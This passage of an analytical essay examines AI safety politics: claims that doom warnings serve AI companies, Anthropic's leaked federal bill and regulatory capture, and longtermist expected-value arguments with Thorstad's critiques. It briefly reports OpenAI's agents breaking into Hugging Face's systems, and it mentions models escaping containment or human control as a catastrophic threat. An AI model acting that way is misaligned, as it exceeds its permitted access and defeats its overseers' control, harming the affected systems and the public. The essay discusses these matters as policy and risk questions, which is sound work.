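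Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suspect a different financial motive. Anthropic and OpenAI spend investors' money very fast, so a slowdown might suit them for reasons unrelated to safety. Sam Altman had just said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, given "everything happening with safety". If talk of doom raises the share price, this was an odd time to postpone the sale. A critic can attribute either choice to greed, by explaining a sale as profiting from the fear and a delay as hiding weak finances, but then the company's decision is not evidence about its motives.

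The effect is easier to establish. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a think tank, describes how Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat to support a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan eventually agreed, and wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of the hacking abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. The news therefore convinced a legislator that the technology was powerful, but it also led her to propose regulating the company, a result few companies would want from advertising.

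In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. A company that persuades officials its product is dangerous risks losing permission to sell it. Warning about danger is therefore much riskier than ordinary advertising, though companies might still think the publicity is worth the risk.

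Many people who give the same warnings have no AI to sell. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of machine learning and a professor in Montreal, signed the extinction statement and now urges people who prioritise safety to leave the leading AI companies. Whether someone has a financial stake in AI, as Altman does through his shares, doesn't determine whether their warning is correct. But the independence of people like Hinton and Bengio does mean that the desire to sell AI cannot explain why the warnings exist. The public record supports the claim that warnings can make AI look more capable, but the claim that companies issue them for this purpose rests on inference.

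### Who pays for the field

In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four co-authors published *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* in the journal First Monday. They argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk had merged into one community, which sustains itself by both recruiting members and producing knowledge. They examined four of its activities: career advice and web forums, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

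These activities can reinforce one another. A career adviser tells a student that AI may be the most important problem in the world. The student joins a forum where others already think so, and later contributes to a forecast or enters an essay competition. The forecast becomes a reason to give the field more money, some of which pays for career advice. A donor who sponsors a competition can also choose its question and judges. People who doubt the basic premise have less reason to take part at any stage, so agreement within the community is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached the same view independently.

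This is a reason to be cautious about the field's surveys and forecasts, but it cannot show that the forecasts are wrong. Most young fields recruit people who already think the subject matters. Climate scientists would agree with one another even if a single foundation had paid for all their training, because they could point to temperature records. AI safety has less evidence of this kind for its largest claims, so how its members come to agree matters more.

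Donors have also paid for people who advise the government. In October 2023 Brendan Bordelon reported in Politico on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. Much of its money came from Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Critics feared that the specialists would steer lawmakers towards focusing on the risk of human extinction and towards licensing rules that could help the two companies. Horizon denied promoting a policy agenda.

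The placements and financial ties are facts, but influence is harder to prove. A fellow might persuade a senator to hold a hearing on bioweapons, or the senator might have hired the fellow because she already planned one. One could compare the bills and questions of offices that had fellows with those of similar offices that applied for a fellow but didn't get one. Privately funded congressional fellowships are common in American science policy, and the best-known AI ethics organisations also depend on a few foundations, such as Ford and MacArthur. Unlike those foundations, the main donors to AI safety had also put money into the laboratories that the field wants to restrain.

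A more immediate problem is that safety researchers depend on the laboratories. They often need a company's permission to study its newest models, and many work for one. Anthropic's draft federal bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, would have written this dependence into law. It required outside evaluators to check each laboratory's models for catastrophic risks but let the laboratory choose and pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the result. An evaluator who wants to be hired again still has a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own securities.

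Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits". Zvi Mowshowitz writes a widely read newsletter about AI and takes extinction risk seriously. He added, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the evaluator would probably be the government's only source of information from inside the laboratory. Anthony Cimino, who heads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company was working on requirements for evaluators and on ways to prevent "evaluator shopping".

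The argument over the draft is also the best evidence against treating the whole field as a tool of the companies. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text had made him "viscerally angry". Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that it would make it even harder than it is now to block an AI that threatens all humanity. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October Anthropic had promised to rewrite part of the draft.

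Other safety groups want to make the companies pay for disasters. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) is a model law that would hold leading developers strictly liable, so victims of a catastrophe would not have to prove that the company was careless. The Institute argues, much as critics of corporate power do, that people cannot trust these companies to take reasonable care.

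### Rules that suit the largest companies

Regulatory capture is regulation that serves the firms it should restrain. A large company can bring it about by supporting rules so demanding that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow them, or by weakening the rules that apply to itself. If a safety programme cost $10 million a year whatever the size of the company, a firm with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.1 percent of it on the programme, while one with $50 million would spend 20 percent. The large firm could welcome this cost if it drove the small one out of the market.

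Recent American safety bills mostly avoid this by exempting small firms. In 2025, a California Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue threshold to SB 53, the state's bill on catastrophic risk, to avoid overburdening startups. Anthropic (2026) proposed a higher threshold in its Advanced AI Framework, published in June. Its rules would cover only developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of training) and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A startup might hesitate to grow past these limits, but the rules would not stop it from entering the market.

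There is better evidence that large companies keep the rules light. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other leading developers already followed. Such a law has some value because it stops companies from abandoning those practices when they become inconvenient, but it requires little change from the companies that helped set the standard.

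California's previous attempt, SB 1047, would have required more of developers and met much more opposition. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it in 2024, while Anthropic sought changes. The LessWrong post *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments* quotes Anthropic as recommending "focusing on deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", so that the state would punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of telling them how to prevent one. Anthropic later said that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down, whereas the version of SB 53 that the committee analysed required them only to disclose whether they could. The two bills that Newsom signed in 2026 also lack a "kill switch" requirement, according to IAPP's *Autonomous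 cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

Anthropic's draft federal bill is the clearest case of a company proposing terms that suit it. Safety advocates compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July 2026. The table relies mainly on Hashim's reading of the draft in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) and on Bullock's comments in Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

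| Subject | Anthropic's draft, as leaked | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves | Must meet standards and hold a licence |
| New safety standards | The Commerce Department cannot set them | Strong powers to make rules |
| Emergency power to halt a model | Weaker: only a federal court can order it | Stronger |
| State laws on disclosure, audits and incident reports | Mostly overridden | Mostly overridden |
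| State orders to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk | Barred | Not barred |

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could halt a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order might harm the developer, users and the public. Calvin points out that the draft did not require the judge to consider how the public might be harmed if the model stayed in use.

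The department would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Zeteo concluded that Anthropic wants to let a model "kill or seriously injure up to 50 people at a stretch". That misreads the threshold, which limits when a court may halt a model. Cimino says the draft would not absolve companies of liability and would leave state common law on liability in place, so a victim's family could still sue.

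Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) makes the stronger objection that the three causes leave out other harms, such as fraud committed with AI. For the same reason, the power would not cover harm spread over many small cases. A hiring program that wrongly rejected 250,000 people and cost each of them $5,000 in lost pay would cause $1.25 billion in losses. That is above the financial threshold, but the government could not use this power because nobody built a weapon, hacked anything or lost control of the program. The power would also not cover a chatbot whose medical advice seriously injured one person a week, or 52 people in a year. Cimino says the threshold comes directly from California law, and under SB 53 only deaths, injuries and damage from a single incident count towards it.

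Anthropic's narrow definition is common in American bills. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, found that all the American bills it compared defined catastrophic risk by more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The European Union also counts violations of rights, environmental harm and disruption of infrastructure. The definition therefore reflects how American lawmakers and safety advocates have separated catastrophic risk from other harms. One argument for this separation is that a judge who can shut down a product used by millions needs a high threshold. The draft also left state laws on civil rights and child safety in place, so states could still prohibit the hiring program. But a company's most common harms would never expose it to the draft's most powerful remedy.

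Even many catastrophic risks might not qualify. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Mowshowitz argues that the draft would not have covered this attack because it killed nobody and did less than $1 billion in damage. That argument is slightly overstated, because the threshold concerns the risk a model poses, and a small incident could help to prove a large danger. Cimino also says the draft requires companies to report when a model escapes containment and gains access to outside systems. But it would be difficult to use a small incident to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge who owes the evaluators no deference.

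The draft also fell short of what Anthropic had asked for. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for giving the government more power to block dangerous models than current law or existing proposals in Congress would. Four months later, Calvin thought the company's draft would probably make it harder for a court to block a dangerous model than it is today. In a passage Mowshowitz reproduces, the June framework also opposed overriding state law unless the federal rules matched its strongest proposals. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, asked how Anthropic could think a bill like its June framework was enough after that summer's incidents.

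Anthropic has a defence against the accusation of simple greed. Bullock called its draft "pretty reasonable" and said other leading laboratories had not offered as much. The draft contained good provisions on company security. It also let a court halt a model that a company uses only internally, which Mowshowitz considers a big improvement on earlier rules. Cimino described the draft as a text for discussion rather than everything the company wants. Anthropic also had reason to fear the government, which had banned it from the Pentagon in February and made it suspend its models in June, so it might have wanted a judge between itself and the president whatever it thought about profits.

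Fear of the president explains the draft's demanding court procedure, but not the whole draft. Neither letting evaluators certify themselves nor stopping a state court from suspending a dangerous model obviously protects a company from political revenge. The record therefore supports the charge that Anthropic offered rules that protected its own interests, but it does not show that Anthropic campaigns for safety in order to obtain such rules.

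If safety laws generally benefited the industry, one would also expect the industry to fund campaigns for them. Most of the large sums have instead supported lighter regulation. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped to launch a political fund called Leading the Future in 2025, with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Meta put $65 million into its own campaign for the 2026 elections, though it later withdrew $25 million. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law, but he signed it.

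Anthropic differs from these companies, but it also lobbies in its own interest. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws in June 2025 and called it "too blunt", according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt' in NYT op-ed*. The company spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. It also spent at least $90,000 in California over the past year on policies that favour data centres. In late October, Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar were close to proposing a bill* (2026) relayed a Punchbowl report that disagreements with Anthropic had stalled a Senate bill on advanced AI. The report relies on unnamed sources and doesn't specify whether Anthropic wanted stronger or weaker terms. If it is accurate, one company could delay a law on catastrophic risk that leaders of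 both parties were ready to propose.

### Remedies that put power in few hands

The best-known safety remedies limit who can build or control advanced AI. A licensing system would let only approved companies train the most capable models. A company that keeps a model closed does not publish its weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), so everyone else has to rent access on the company's terms. Controls on advanced chips favour whoever already has them. Monitoring large training runs requires someone to watch what data centre customers are doing. A remedy can therefore concentrate power even if its designers have no financial interest and the danger is real.

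Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, develop this objection in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because businesses and governments adopt new methods slowly even when laboratories invent them quickly. They use "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, for the policy of keeping powerful AI away from most people, and they give two main reasons against it. It is hard to enforce because knowledge spreads and the cost of training a model of a given ability falls, so governments would have to restrict more and more people to achieve the same result. If it succeeded, society would depend on a few providers, so one mistake or successful attack could affect everyone who uses their models.

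They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to prevent, absorb and repair damage no matter who has the technology. For example, a request for a polite message from a bank usually looks the same whether a bank or a thief will send it. Training models to refuse such requests would inconvenience banks, and thieves could use another model. Email providers can see who sends a message and to how many people, so they are better placed to stop fraudulent emails. Resilience spreads the work of defence over many institutions and doesn't require one authority to decide who may build AI.

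This works best when each harm is small enough to notice and repair. A bank can refund a customer and improve its filter before the next attack, but nobody can recall an engineered virus once it has spread. Mowshowitz makes this point in objecting to Anthropic's comparison of its court procedure to workplace safety rules. He argues that regulators can weigh ordinary dangers against benefits, but that mistakes with the most advanced AI may include a permanent loss of control. Slow adoption is also less reassuring when the danger begins inside a laboratory, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face before ordinary businesses had adopted them.

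The disagreement therefore depends on how much irreversible harm one model could do. If it could do little, Narayanan and Kapoor have the better case, because restrictions would create monopolies for a small gain in safety. Some restriction may be justified despite its political harms if a single release could start a pandemic, since better email filters and hospitals would not be enough. Their warning about dependence on a few providers would still apply, so a government that licensed three companies, for example, would have to plan for the failure or misconduct of each.

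Safety advocates also have to choose who should hold the power. Bullock explained that strong powers to write rules and shut down models are the easiest for a president to abuse against a company he dislikes. The weak powers in Anthropic's draft would protect companies from such a president, but would also make it harder for a responsible president to stop a reckless company. Mowshowitz wants the government to be able to stop a model first and argue afterwards, with a quick challenge in court. This would at least make any abuse visible, though a company might lose weeks of revenue before a judge heard the case.

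Amodei's call for a slowdown raises the same problem among the companies. Each company fears that rivals will overtake it if it slows down alone, so he suggested allowing the largest ones to coordinate. Wimbish and Dayen call this "cartelization". Competition law normally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because they can use such agreements to raise prices or exclude newcomers. A government could permit an agreement limited to safety and read the minutes of the meetings, but it would have to distinguish limits needed for safety from those that merely suit the companies, and much of the expertise for that is inside the companies.

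Not every safety proposal concentrates power. Whistleblower protections give employees some power over their employers, strict liability gives some to victims, and public incident reports give journalists and researchers information. Reports that go only to the Commerce Department help one agency much more than they help the public. Kalluri's question therefore distinguishes these measures better than the label "AI safety" does. The charge of concentrating power fits licensing, closed models and chip controls because of how they work, whatever their supporters' motives.

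### The same accusation from the right

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a rush of state laws that he said was damaging startups. Many critics on the left had similarly argued that warnings about AI give companies an advantage, although they want much stricter regulation of AI companies than he does.

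Sacks and critics on the left can make the same accusation because "capture" covers rules that are too strict as well as rules that are too weak. Sacks fears laws so burdensome that only the largest companies can comply, so he wants fewer of them. Critics on the left worry that those companies can ignore weak laws, and they want stronger ones, along with liability and limits on monopoly. Both gain from discrediting the same warnings. If fear of AI is a sales strategy, Sacks can dismiss the state laws, and AI ethics researchers can argue that lawmakers should listen to someone else. Sacks also had a background in technology investment, so anyone who rejects Anthropic's arguments because of its interests should examine his interests too.

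The record fits the left's version better. Amodei answered Sacks by noting that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53. In 2026, Anthropic offered Congress a draft that would override the core of that law and of New York's RAISE Act. That is an unlikely step for a company that planned to burden rivals with state rules, but it fits one that wanted to replace strong state rules with a weak federal one.

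The Trump administration has also opposed laws that put their heaviest duties on the largest AI companies. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a Republican's AI bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill covered only developers of the largest models, with the heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, so concern for small startups can explain little of this opposition. The administration may have objected to separate state rules in general, which is a coherent position but unrelated to regulatory capture.

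Congress may soon give a better test of what the companies want. On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a plan to turn the FRONTIER Act into a federal minimum, so that more protective state laws would survive. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats had just won both chambers. That improves the plan's chances. A company that wants strong rules everywhere could support a federal minimum, while one that mainly wants relief from state laws would have little reason to and would have to explain its objection.

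## The expected-value case for the far future and the objections to it

Some people who fund or work in AI safety came to it through a moral argument about future generations. The soundness of that argument doesn't depend on who profits from safety laws. Some critics object to longtermism over race, class or democratic legitimacy, but moral philosophers have mostly attacked the argument's premises.

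*The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), by two Oxford philosophers, gives the standard version of the argument. It later became a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), a collection by supporters and critics. Greaves and MacAskill use "the far future" to mean everything from about a hundred years from now. They claim that in the most important decisions people face today, any option close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the next hundred years. Saving a child from malaria is still a large benefit, but they think people can achieve far larger ones.

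### The argument in premises

In slightly simplified form, the argument runs:

1. On average across the possible futures, an enormous number of people are still to live.
2. Welfare matters equally whenever it occurs, and more total welfare is better.
3. When outcomes are uncertain, the better option is the one with the higher expected value.
4. People today can change the probability that the world ends up in a very good or very bad condition that then lasts for ages.
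5. So the best options for the far future have an expected benefit many times larger than anything people can do for the next century.
6. The most important decisions people face today include how to spend money on doing good and which career to choose, and premise 5 holds for both.
7. Therefore far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today.

For premise 1, Greaves and MacAskill first consider only Earth. If ten billion people live in each century and humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, 10¹⁴ people (a hundred trillion) are still to come. Settling other planets or creating conscious software would raise the number so much that the largest scenario accounts for most of the expected total. Even a 0.01 percent chance that humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² people to that total. They use 10²⁴ as their main estimate but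 also test 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁴.

Premise 4 responds to the concern that the effects of any action fade. The argument for it relies on "persistent states", conditions that last a very long time once the world is in them. Extinction is one, because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Another is a world ruled by a superintelligent AI that has escaped human control or serves a dictator, because software can copy itself and does not age.

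The table shows their estimates for premise 5, in expected lives saved per $100. The benchmark for near-term spending is malaria bednets, which save a life for about $4,000.

| Spending | 10¹⁴ future people | 10¹⁸ | 10²⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Preventing pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
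| Bednets, counting only near-term benefits | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If humanity stays on Earth, only AI safety has a higher expected value than bednets, and its estimate has the least evidence behind it. Greaves and MacAskill assume a 0.1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which they consider very cautious, and that $1 billion would prevent 1 percent of such catastrophes. They acknowledge that no hard quantitative evidence supports estimates of this kind.

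They are also unsure whether strong longtermism would still hold if the world already spent a tenth of its income on such work. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney similarly conclude that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of the view and leave open whether a more far-reaching form is true.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, had made a similar case with rounder numbers. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, they will live 10¹⁸ years between them, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Suppose that someone reduces the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10⁻², so the reduction is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, and the expected gain is

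10¹⁶ lives × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives.

A reduction in risk too small to measure would therefore be worth as much as saving 100 million people. Bostrom considered these assumptions conservative because they leave out space settlement and digital minds. But the multiplication is correct only if all 10¹⁶ lives are lived after humanity avoids this catastrophe.

### If the danger never passes

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University who co-edited the 2025 volume, challenges that assumption in *High risk, low reward*. He accepts premises 2 and 3 for the sake of argument. Many longtermists put the risk of existential catastrophe this century at around 20 percent, and he asks what follows if later centuries are just as dangerous.

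Let each century of human life be worth *v*, and let *r* be the probability of extinction in each century. A century counts only if humanity survives it. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − *r*, the chance of surviving two is (1 − *r*)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore a geometric series:

*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*

With a 20 percent risk per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. With a 0.1 percent risk, it is worth 999.

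Now suppose that someone cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f*, from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, without affecting later centuries. The chance of getting through this century rises by *fr*. Getting through is worth this century, *v*, plus the future after it, *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*, which together make *v*/*r*. The gain is

*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given percentage doesn't depend on how high the risk is. A 10 percent cut is worth a tenth of a century's value whether the risk is 20 percent or 0.2 percent, because when the risk is higher, the same cut removes more of it but protects a future with less expected value. Even removing this century's risk entirely would gain only one century's worth of value.

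Longtermists could object that later centuries may be better than ours. If the risk is 20 percent per century and the *n*th century is worth *n* times as much as this one, cutting this century's risk by 10 percent gains half of this century's value. If the *n*th century is worth *n*² times as much, the same cut gains 4.5 times this century's value. If all centuries were equally valuable, a far more ambitious 10 percent cut in the risk of this century and every later one would gain five-ninths of this century's value.

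The result greatly reduces Bostrom's figure. If a billion people are alive at a time and each lives a hundred years, a century contains 10⁹ lives. If the risk stays at 20 percent per century, surviving this century is worth 5 × 10⁹ lives, so a reduction of 10⁻⁸ in the risk saves 50 lives on average instead of 100 million. Greaves and MacAskill's figure for AI, assuming humanity stays on Earth, falls from 100 lives per $100 to 0.05, which is twice the figure for bednets instead of 4,000 times. A higher estimate of the risk from AI would raise their figure in proportion.

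The best reply is that risk may fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils", in which a civilisation acquires the power to destroy itself and either learns to control that power or perishes. Suppose the risk is 0.2 this century and 0.0001 in every century afterwards. By the same reasoning as before, getting through this century is worth *v*/0.0001, or 10,000*v*. Cutting this century's risk by 10 percent raises the chance of getting through by 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so it gains about 200*v* instead of 0.1*v*.

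This works only if the danger passes soon, because humanity has to survive every perilous century to reach the safe ones. If the danger lasts two centuries, cutting the risk in the first century gains 160*v*. The gain falls to about 27*v* if the danger lasts ten centuries, about 3*v* if it lasts twenty, and back to about 0.1*v* if it lasts fifty. Risk also has to fall a long way, because if it drops only to 1 percent after this century, the gain is 2*v*.

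Thorstad doubts that risk will fall so far or so fast, because new technology created most of the danger and future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, for instance by uniting. Thorstad answers that a country with 5 percent of the world's people would have at most twenty times as much reason to prevent extinction if it became part of a united humanity, far less than the argument requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner has argued that as societies grow richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should eventually spend enough on safety to bring risk close to zero. Thorstad objects that the most serious risks come from technology rather than consumption, and that some safety technology is dangerous, since a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also send them towards it.

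There are other reasons to expect risk to fall. Mathers, in an online discussion of Thorstad's work, points out that most threats apart from AI endanger a single planet, so risk might drop sharply once people lived in dozens of distant colonies. Advanced AI could also end the danger by putting civilisation under one authority able to manage every other risk. Thorstad sets this possibility aside because he thinks the question is too large for his paper. The omission is significant because many longtermists expect AI to determine how the future goes.

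None of these arguments shows that risk will probably fall, but an expected-value calculation doesn't require that. If the safe future in the example has only a 1 percent chance, and risk otherwise stays constant, the 10 percent cut gains about 2.1*v*, still 21 times as much as under constant risk. Thorstad grants that, under many assumptions, a one-in-a-million chance of a sufficiently safe future would make reducing risk astronomically valuable again. His result therefore refutes longtermist arguments that assume risk is high now and will stay equally high forever, but not longtermism in general.

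### Shedding zeroes

Thorstad responds to this problem by combining objections, whereas critics usually look for a single flaw that would defeat longtermism. In his approach, which he calls "shedding zeroes", several corrections each make the estimate many times smaller. Ordinary moral considerations, such as a duty to repair past injustice, might then outweigh what remains. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) proposes three corrections. *Ethics* published it in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

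One correction is to consider the risk in each century instead of the total risk over a billion years. For humanity to have even a 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving ten million centuries, the risk per century must be about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is roughly 100,000 times lower than 20 percent. Bostrom's reduction in risk seems tiny but therefore requires an enormous improvement in safety.

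However, people today don't have to bring about that improvement themselves. If risk might fall for other reasons, preventing extinction now preserves the chance of a long future. If there is a 1 percent chance that humanity becomes safe enough to live all of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives, cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ is worth a million lives. If the chance is one in a million, the long future contributes only 100 lives. Bostrom's figure of 100 million is right only if it is nearly certain that a humanity which survives this century will be safe for a billion years.

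Thorstad's correction for background risk accounts for the dangers that remain after someone reduces one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to cut the risk of biological catastrophe by 1 percent. Assuming that humanity would otherwise last a million years, one of their models gives a cost of $18 to $50 per year of life saved. Thorstad adds a total risk of 20 percent per century and counts only the reduction in this century's biological risk, which raises the cost to between $35,000 and $100,000. If the total risk is 1 percent per century, the cost is $1,800 to $5,000. The best global health programmes save a year of life for about $100. But many governments value a year of life at tens of thousands of dollars, so they might still fund the biological risk programme without taking any special view about the far future.

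He also questions the estimates of how many people will live in the future. Bostrom, Greaves and MacAskill estimate how many people Earth or other places could support, whereas demographers study how many children people have. The economists Mike Geruso and Dean Spears project that if fertility settles at 1.66 births per woman, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. A reduction of 10⁻⁸ would then save at most about 300 lives.

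Demographic forecasts describe the most likely future, however, and unlikely futures can dominate an average. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 1 percent chance of a trillion people per century for 100 million years gives an expected number of people 100 times that of a future with ten billion per century for a million years. A commenter on *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum post that criticises Thorstad, similarly complained that academic critics neglect uncertainty about which model is right. Anyone who accepts this reply must also accept that extremely unlikely futures can dominate the average. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) mentions a possible future with 10⁵² people. Even a one in 10³⁰ chance of that future adds 10²² people to the average, far more than would live in an ordinary Earthbound future.

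Another demographic objection accepts that the far future matters but denies that extinction deserves special priority. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) compare the share of future lives that a disaster prevents with the share of present lives it ends. For extinction, both are 100 percent. If a war kills 10 percent of people and the population never recovers, the war also prevents about 10 percent of future lives, so the ratio is the same. Extinction is disproportionately bad only if the population would at least partly recover after a smaller disaster.

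Alexandrie and Eden examined three standard population models and found that they don't guarantee the population will recover after a disaster, according to their summary in Tremlett (2025), *Summary thread*. When a disaster kills people but spares buildings and machines, only the Malthusian model, in which resources limit the population, clearly predicts a recovery. When it destroys people, capital and natural resources in equal proportion, none of the three does. These results strengthen the case for preventing large wars and famines, but a longtermist can accept them, because the reason for preventing such disasters is still their effect on distant generations.

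Ord's chapter in the same volume compares extinction with other ways of changing the future. He plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and takes the area under it as the value of the whole future. Bringing progress forward by a year usually adds an amount that doesn't grow with humanity's lifespan, and it does harm if it also brings forward humanity's end. The value of reducing existential risk does grow with humanity's lifespan, but Thorstad's argument implies that this lifespan will be short if risk stays high.

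### Tiny probabilities

Each of these replies multiplies a small probability by a huge payoff, which premise 3 allows however small the probability is. Anyone who reasons this way seems vulnerable to Pascal's mugging, a problem that also affects Huw Price's "big bang, low bar" rule. In a less fanciful case from Greaves and MacAskill, you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a million people on average, but if you choose it, the thousand people will almost certainly die and no one will be saved.

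Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it prefers a gamble with a large enough prize to any certain option, however good that option is and however small the chance of winning. Ignoring very small probabilities would avoid this, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas showed in 2020 that it creates other problems. In a numerical version of their argument, you begin with 1,000 lives saved for certain. At each step, you multiply the prize by ten and reduce the chance of winning by 1 percent of its current value. Each step looks like an excellent trade, but after about 2,750 steps the chance of winning is one in a trillion, and the gamble is the kind that seemed absurd.

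There are three ways out:

- accept that the last gamble is better than the certain rescue, which is fanaticism;
- refuse some step, and hold that no prize, however large, makes up for a slight fall in probability, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity;
- deny transitivity, the principle that if B is better than A and C is better than B, then C is better than A.

Beckstead and Thomas show that timidity, though it may sound like common sense, leads to extreme caution in some cases and can make the choice between two options depend on what is happening somewhere that neither could affect. Hayden Wilkinson, in his paper *In Defense of Fanaticism*, concludes that it is better to accept fanaticism than such consequences. He argues, for example, that people who reject fanaticism must sometimes make a judgement they know they would reverse if they learned more, whatever they learned.

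These arguments show that every available theory has a disturbing consequence, but they don't show that fanaticism is true. Someone may be more confident that the thousand people should live than that betterness is always transitive. Greaves and MacAskill think fanaticism is one of the most plausible reasons their argument might fail, and they conclude only tentatively that it doesn't.

They also reply that the relevant probabilities are not so small. By their estimate, spending $1 billion on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, while cyclists sensibly wear helmets against risks of one in a million. A $10,000 donation has a proportionally smaller chance, about one in ten billion. But if a $1 billion project is worthwhile, it is hard to see why dividing the cost among 100,000 donors would make funding it fanatical.

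The comparison with helmets covers only the chance of averting the catastrophe. An astronomical payoff also requires humanity to become safe and numerous afterwards. If the chance of that is one in a million, the combined probability is one in a hundred billion, even when the whole $1 billion is spent. Strong longtermism avoids fanaticism only if a long, safe future is reasonably likely.

### Effects nobody can foresee

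Even someone willing to take risks needs some estimate of the probabilities. Most choices affect the distant future in ways nobody can predict. Delaying a driver by a minute may change when a couple conceives a child, and so who their descendants are. Those descendants could include a tyrant or a great scientist. Greaves argued in 2016 that such effects don't matter for ordinary choices, because they are as likely to be good as bad and so cancel out in expectation.

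Cases are harder when people have reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones but no way to weigh them. Saving children from malaria, for instance, could change population growth, economic development and political stability, with very different results centuries later, and these effects won't necessarily cancel out.

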